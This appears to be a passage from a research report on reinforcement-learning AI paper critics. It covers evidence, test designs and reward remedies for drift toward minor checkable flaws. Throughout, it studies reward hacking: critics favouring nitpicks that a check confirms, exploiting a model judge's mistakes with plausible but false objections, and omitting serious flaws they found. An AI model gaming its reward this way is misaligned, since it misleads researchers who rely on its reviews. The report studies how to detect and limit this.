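| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics with answer key, half conversation with reward model | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on verifiable mathematics greatly improved the model's conversation, as the opposing view predicts. But directly rewarding conversation produced more than twice the gain on AlpacaEval and 1.4 times the gain on Arena-Hard. More verifiable data doesn't seem to close the gap, since a comparable model trained on about 230,000 verifiable questions from many fields reached only 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

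The gap remained when Yin and colleagues adjusted the Arena-Hard scores for style, so longer or better-formatted answers don't fully explain it. The reward model and the judge may still share some biases, which would favour the models trained on conversation.

Transfer also worked in the other direction. The model trained only on conversation almost matched the one trained on mathematics with an answer key, but did somewhat worse on the hardest competition problems.

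These results make it less likely that rewarding checkable work damages other skills, but they probably overstate the benefit for a critic. The model was a base model with a score of 4.3, so almost any training could teach it to answer questions properly, which a capable critic can already do. More importantly, each model had to answer the prompt it was given, so it never faced the choice between checkable and uncheckable tasks that drives drift.

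Other evidence is mixed. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) cites several studies in which better reasoning also helped on tasks that don't seem to need it. *PaperCritic*'s gains outside science are weak evidence on this question, because its reward wasn't limited to checkable flaws.

Tu and colleagues review research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and describe a closer parallel to drift. Developers often train models to follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The models tend to overfit to the small set of constraints used in training and do poorly on new ones. This gap appears on IF-Bench, a benchmark of 58 constraints from outside the usual training sets, although the same work found that verifiable rewards can also improve performance on new constraints. A critic trained only on statcheck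 and GRIM could have a similar problem, since those checks cover a very narrow range of faults.

The review also covers a dispute about what this kind of training does. In several studies, it mostly made models more reliable at producing answers they could already produce, and their answers became less varied. If the same happens to a critic, a conceptual objection it raises in one critique out of eight could disappear, because the reward never reinforces it. Other studies found that long training with suitable safeguards led to solutions that repeated sampling from the original model did not reach.

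Transfer also seems to depend on the field. According to Tu and colleagues, training in mathematics, code and science brings broad benefits, while less common areas, such as work with tables, improve mainly when the training covers them directly. Recomputing a statistic draws on mathematics and code, but deciding whether a control group is adequate takes much rarer knowledge of the particular field, so that skill is probably harder to improve indirectly.

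### What existing critics emphasise

Several studies have asked people whether AI critics dwell on minor points. The results show what critics tend to emphasise before any training on mechanical checks, and how they behave under other rewards. They can't show whether training on mechanical checks leads critics to favour checkable but minor flaws, because none of the critics studied were trained that way.

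*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early example of a critic trained by reinforcement learning. It reviewed short programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in most of the training programs, then ranked several critiques of each program. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used it to train the critic. It instructed the contractors to prefer accurate, complete and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks.

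The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch a given bug, but also the more likely it was to include a nitpick or an invented bug. McAleese and colleagues could shift this balance without retraining. They generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest value of

reward model score + k × number of passages criticised

A higher k produced more complete critiques with more spurious claims. They didn't know which balance was best.

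CriticGPT made fewer spurious claims than ChatGPT but still many more than human reviewers, even though its reward discouraged them. This is weak evidence about drift toward minor flaws, because the study counts nitpicks and invented bugs together. A mechanical check would refute an invented bug but could confirm a nitpick, which may be a true claim about a trivial fault. A reward from checks could therefore reduce invented bugs and increase nitpicks.

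The study also offers some support for transfer. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second person reviewed flawless-rated answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and the critiques may have persuaded some reviewers. About three quarters of the flags didn't lead to a substantially lower rating.

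AAAI ran a more recent and much larger test at its 2026 conference, where it added an AI review to the human ones for every main-track paper. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) surveyed authors and committee members and got 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents used a scale from −2 to 2 to rate their agreement with statements about a review.

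AI reviews scored 0.38 points worse than human reviews for overemphasising minor issues, the largest of their three disadvantages. Their largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, where they scored 0.67 points better. In written comments, the most common complaint specific to the AI reviews was poor judgment of novelty, significance and impact, and nitpicking was also among the top five.

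People chose whether to answer, so the respondents may not be typical, and the differences were larger among authors, who have a stake in the reviews of their own papers. The system was a series of prompts to an existing language model and was not trained on the quality of its reviews. The tendency to dwell on minor points can therefore arise without a reward from mechanical checks, so a later critic that nitpicks did not necessarily learn to do so from such a reward.

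A second experiment by Biswas and colleagues suggests that serious points can get lost when a system combines its findings into a review. They planted 783 errors of five kinds in published papers. The system examined each paper in five stages, one for each kind of error, and then combined the findings into a review. For four kinds, the final review caught more errors than the dedicated stage did. For errors about the significance of the work, the dedicated stage caught 53% and the final review only 45%, so the system had found some of these errors and then left them out. The experiment involved no reward, but a critic allowed only a limited number of claims could learn to do the same.

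In a study by Kim and colleagues, scientists rated the AI reviewers' correct criticisms as more significant on average than those of the best human reviewer of each paper, which seems to point the other way. On a scale from 0 to 2, the averages were 1.61 for GPT-5.2, 1.56 for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 1.53 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.39 for the best human reviewer. The AI reviewers were less often correct, at 82% to 86% compared with 92%. Yet one of the main weaknesses the scientists described in their comments was an overly critical stance on minor issues.

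The AI reviewers' limit of five criticisms per paper may explain part of this. Human reviews contained almost nine on average, and a longer list has more room for typos and small requests. The comments also describe memorable cases rather than how often something happened.

Exaggerating a minor issue is also different from choosing minor issues over serious ones. Of 260 comments on weaknesses, 54 were about the AI reviewer not knowing what was normal in the field, and 46 were about its demands being too harsh or out of scope. In one case, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because research teams at CERN normally keep such material internal. A mechanical check could confirm that the details are missing, and a reward based on that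 check would encourage the objection.

The scientists mostly praised work that resembles mechanical checking. Of 132 comments on strengths, 45 were about statistical and methodological rigour, 28 about reading the source code and 15 about spotting inconsistencies between sections. One expert was impressed that an AI reviewer had looked at the code, which the expert usually didn't have time to do. Rewards from mechanical checks would therefore strengthen what these critics already do well but do little to teach them which objections matter in a given field.

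## Measuring and limiting the shift toward minor flaws

To test whether mechanical checks cause drift, a developer could train two critics that differ only in their reward. Both would start from the same language model and train on the same papers for the same number of steps. One would get its reward from mechanical checks and the other from model judges, as in *PaperCritic*. The starting model would be the baseline.

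### A test for drift

All three critics review a new set of papers with the same prompt. Each returns five claims per paper, with the most important first.

Critics have to be compared on the same number of claims because longer lists catch more flaws. In Litvak's test, the best system made 512 comments and the worst made 125. List length can also change which critic looks better. On the *FLAWS* benchmark, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 and Grok 4 each found 16.3% of the errors with the first three passages they flagged. With up to ten passages, DeepSeek found 35.2% and Grok 23.4%, largely because DeepSeek usually flagged nine passages and Grok only four or five.

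The prompt has to be the same because wording alone can shift a critic's attention. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with a 471-word prompt that asks the critic to examine citations, numbers, mathematics and consistency. The 471-word prompt raised detection of numerical and mathematical errors in all eight comparisons. Detection of "general issues", which range from typos to an abstract that contradicts the body, rose in four comparisons and fell in four. On astrophysics papers, for example, the coding agent Claude Code's detection rate rose from 42.2% to 88.9% for numerical errors but fell from 44.4% to 33.3% for general issues. With 15 papers per field, some of these differences could be due to chance. A 5,946-word prompt with detailed instructions raised detection of general issues in all eight comparisons, so looking for checkable errors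 doesn't have to reduce detection of other flaws.

The test needs three measures. The first is recall by type of flaw, with separate figures for minor checkable flaws, serious checkable flaws and serious flaws that no check can confirm. Severity and type should vary independently, as in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, which plants each type of error at three levels of severity. Its numerical errors range from a mismatch in the second decimal to percentages that add up to more than 100. Without this range, a critic that got better at finding serious numerical errors could be mistaken for one that had shifted toward trivial ones.

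Another measure is the share of claims that experts call consequential when they don't know which critic made them. If three critics each make five claims about each of 100 papers, there are 1,500 claims to rate. Rating each one once would take about 240 hours at the pace of the scientists who rated criticisms for Kim and colleagues. Ryu and colleagues used a quicker method to compare *PaperCritic* with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Seven experts each read one paper with an anonymous review from each model, then picked the five best points across the two reviews. Of the 35 chosen points, 19 came from *PaperCritic*, but seven papers are too few to establish a difference between the models.

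The last measure is whether a critic still finds a serious flaw when minor ones are present. The developer makes two copies of each paper. The first contains a serious flaw that no check can confirm. The second adds five misprints, enough to fill the critic's list. If recall of the serious flaw is lower on the second copy, the misprints are displacing it from the list.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested for a related effect in papers with four planted errors each. Reviewers detected 50% of errors when the most severe of the other three was "clear" and 45% when it was "blatant". The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 11.8 points to a rise of 1.2, so the effect could be zero. No paper had only one planted error, so the experiment couldn't compare these detection rates with the rate for errors that appear alone.

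A small test could easily miss drift. Suppose that on 30% of papers, one of two critics finds the main flaw and the other misses it. The developer would need roughly 230 papers to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in recall at the usual .05 level. The developer should also repeat training with different random seeds, because a single run may not be typical, and Ryu and colleagues report single runs.

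### What would count as drift or transfer

The comparison that matters most is recall on serious flaws that no check can confirm.

| Result for the critic trained on checks | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Lower recall than the untrained model and the critic trained on judged rewards | Drift |
| Higher recall than the untrained model | Transfer |
| Higher recall than the untrained model, but well below the critic trained on judged rewards | Transfer, though rewarding such flaws directly works better |
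| About the same recall as the untrained model | Neither |
| Higher recall when the flaw is alone, lower when misprints are present | Better skill, but drift in what the critic reports |

If both trained critics have lower recall than the untrained model, the cause may be something they share, such as the training papers or the required format, rather than the mechanical reward.

The result should be called drift toward minor flaws only if the share of consequential claims also falls. A critic that reports fewer design flaws but more statistical errors that overturn conclusions has changed its emphasis, but its reviews may be just as useful.

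The last row of the table matters because a critic can find a flaw and leave it out, as Fang and colleagues' agent did. A developer can check for this by asking the critic for 15 claims instead of five. If the serious flaw appears in the longer list, the critic can still find it but ranks it too low.

### Two benchmarks with planted errors

*FLAWS* is the better source of serious flaws. A language model reads a machine-learning paper, lists its main claims and alters the text to undermine one of them. One such paper studies reviewers who collude by bidding on each other's submissions, and claims that they obtain up to 30% of the papers they want. In the original formula, a bid doubles the score used to assign reviewers, from 0.26 to 0.52 for a typical text similarity of 0.52. The altered formula adds only 0.1, which raises the score to 0.36. Bids then have much less influence, so the described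 method no longer supports the 30% claim.

GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated about 13,000 such errors in 623 papers. The researchers discarded an error if the model that generated it judged it too easy or found it when asked to look for errors. They then kept one error per paper from each model, which left 713. People checked 118 errors and judged 110 to be valid.

Each tested model could return up to ten passages, ranked by seriousness. The best, GPT 5, found 39.1% of the errors, and its top-ranked passage contained the error in 9.0% of cases. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The scoring compares passages and ignores explanations, so a critic that quotes the right passage gets credit even if its explanation is wrong. A drift test would also have to check the explanation.

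Of the 713 errors, 361 concern assumptions, 181 concern algorithms or proofs, and 97 concern the analysis. *FLAWS* ranks the models within these three categories, with GPT 5 first in each, but gives no detection rates for them. Only 19 errors concern reported results, because the filters removed most errors of that kind. The benchmark therefore suits the part of the test about flaws that are hard to check, but someone would still have to remove the cases that a program could confirm.

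A developer could use the benchmark of checkable flaws from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, August 2026). It contains 55 submissions to ICLR 2026 with 145 planted errors, including altered numbers, reversed conclusions and descriptions that don't match a figure. Each error contradicts something that remains in the paper, so a careful reader can detect it. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the papers with and without figures. The table gives detection rates for three kinds of error under an ordinary review prompt.

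| Planted error | Qwen, text only | Qwen, with figures | Pixtral, text only | Pixtral, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim, such as "significantly outperforms" with p = 0.08 | 28% | 17% | 67% | 71% |
| Number in the abstract or introduction that contradicts the results | 1% | 3% | 36% | 20% |
| Reversed trend, such as accuracy falling instead of rising | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

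Overall, the models detected 12.1% of the errors. Adding a one-sentence instruction to cross-check the paper raised this to 22.2%. Neither model reliably checked a visual error against its figure.

The models were best at catching the error that a simple rule could catch, and they never noticed a reversed trend, even though such an error could overturn a conclusion. The drift test needs the untrained model as a baseline to account for such differences. Pixtral-Large also proposed the errors and judged the reviews, although its verdicts matched a human recheck in 92.1% of 63 cases.

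Both benchmarks cover machine learning. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* plants four kinds of error in papers from eight subject areas, and the best system it tested found 71.6% of the errors. For missing information, a developer could use Litvak's deletions. In one paper, he removed the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged either omission.

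### How planted errors differ from natural ones

A planted error usually contradicts the rest of the paper, because the original results and conclusions are still there. An author's own mistake often carries through the code, tables and conclusions, so they agree with one another. Training on mechanical checks may make a critic good at finding contradictions. It could then do well on planted "conceptual" errors without getting better at judging research design, and in that case the test would overstate transfer. The test should therefore include unaltered papers with flaws that experts identified or that authors later acknowledged, as in SPOT.

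The designer also chooses how difficult the planted errors are. The models found almost everything in Litvak's first set, so he made the errors subtler and deleted more text. *FLAWS* keeps errors that one of two models missed, which may put critics built on those models at a disadvantage.

The mix of errors is artificial too. Litvak suggests estimating the natural mix from the errors that AI reviewers find in real papers, adjusted for how often they miss each type. If a system finds 20 errors of one type and catches 10% of planted errors of that type, the papers would contain about 200. The method assumes that natural and planted errors are equally easy to find and that the system's findings are correct. It cannot estimate how common an error type is if no system can find it.

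### Remedies and their costs

Nobody has tested a remedy for the shift toward minor flaws in a research critic trained on mechanical checks. Severity judgments, mixed rewards and separate checking tools have some support from other settings. Caps on each type of flaw and rewards for the order of claims are only proposals.

The grader could reward a claim only if correcting the error changes a main conclusion. Someone would first have to list the conclusions and decide what would overturn each one. The grader would then need the code and data to rerun the analysis with the correction, often separately for each claim. Rewards would become rare, and a sharp threshold would distort them. A correction that moves a p-value from .049 to .051 would earn the full reward, while one that halves a large effect might earn nothing.

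BuggyMLE uses a similar test to find which planted bugs lower a project's results, but it trains a repair agent rather than a critic. The nearest example among critics is *PaperCritic*, whose reward requires a point to be substantive. Removing that requirement lowered recall. Even with it, complaints about inconsistent notation or equations rose from 0.3% of the critic's points before reinforcement learning to 9.5% afterwards. Such complaints can be serious if true, but the share that were sound was 25 percentage points lower than for the critic's other points.

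**Capping each type of flaw.** Suppose the grader rewards at most one numerical misprint per paper. In the earlier example, checks confirmed 80% of numerical claims and 6% of conceptual ones, and the critic could make five claims. If outcomes are independent, a second numerical claim adds 0.16 to the expected reward, because it earns a reward only if the first fails. A third adds 0.03, less than the 0.06 from a conceptual claim. The critique with the highest expected reward then has two numerical and three conceptual claims, instead of five numerical ones.

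The incentive is weak, though. That critique earns 1.14 on average, compared with 1.00 for five numerical claims, and chance will often hide the difference. A cap also teaches the critic to stop after one statistical error in a paper that has several serious ones. Capping misprints therefore makes more sense than capping all numerical errors.

**Limiting and ordering claims.** A grader could accept only a few claims and give more weight to those at the top of the list. The limit saves readers time but lowers recall. On *FLAWS*, GPT 5 found 39.1% of errors with ten passages and 19.2% with three. Weighting claims by position helps only if the grader rewards serious flaws more. If every confirmed claim is worth the same, the critic will learn to start with the one most likely to be confirmed, often a misprint.

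**Judging uncheckable claims.** Experts or models could score the claims that no check can decide, but experts are slow and models make mistakes that a critic can exploit. In *PaperCritic*, the model that judged severity and relevance to a main claim had an average correlation of only about 0.6 with GPT-5.4, which it was meant to approximate. The developer also has to balance the reward from these judgments against the reward from checks. A mixed reward worked well for Yin and colleagues, but they didn't train critics.

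The mechanical checks could run as ordinary software, and the critic could learn to find the flaws they don't cover. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tests Skepthical, a system of this kind. Separate modules check numbers with Python, mathematics with computer algebra, and citations by reading the cited papers, while a group of language models looks for general issues.

Skepthical found 70.6% of the planted errors in astrophysics papers and 76.7% in machine-learning papers. A single call to GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt found 68.9% and 76.1%, so the separate tools brought no clear overall gain. According to a classification by Claude, the numerical module identified 27 of the 36 numerical errors that Skepthical caught in astrophysics, but the mathematical module identified only 7 of 31. When the numerical module missed an error, it was mostly because it never selected the relevant statement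 for a check. A trained critic could help by choosing what to check, even if software does the calculation.

None of this tests whether a critic trained only on the remaining flaws avoids drift. Such a critic would have to get almost all its reward from judges and would lose any benefit from learning to check things carefully.

### Two remedies on the invented paper

Suppose the invented paper also contains two small misprints, a wrong percentage and a wrong count, and a critic may make three claims. The table compares three critiques. The basic reward is 1 for each claim that a check confirms. The first remedy rewards only claims about errors that change a conclusion. The second adds 0.5 for an uncheckable claim that a model judge accepts. In this example, the judge accepts the objection about the experimenters.

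| Reward | Three misprints, including the degrees of freedom | Lost significance and two misprints | Lost significance, one misprint and the experimenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic reward | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Only changed conclusions | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Basic reward plus judge | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Only changed conclusions, plus judge | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

Under the basic reward, the critique that mentions the experimenters scores lowest. Rewarding only changed conclusions removes the advantage of reporting misprints, but the critic still gains nothing by pointing out the problem with the experimenters. Adding the judge to the basic reward isn't enough, because reporting a misprint still brings twice the reward of an accepted objection. With both remedies, the critique that covers the two most serious problems scores highest.

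The combined reward still depends on the judge. If the judge also accepts plausible but false objections, a critique that reports the lost significance and makes two such objections would score 2, more than any critique in the table.
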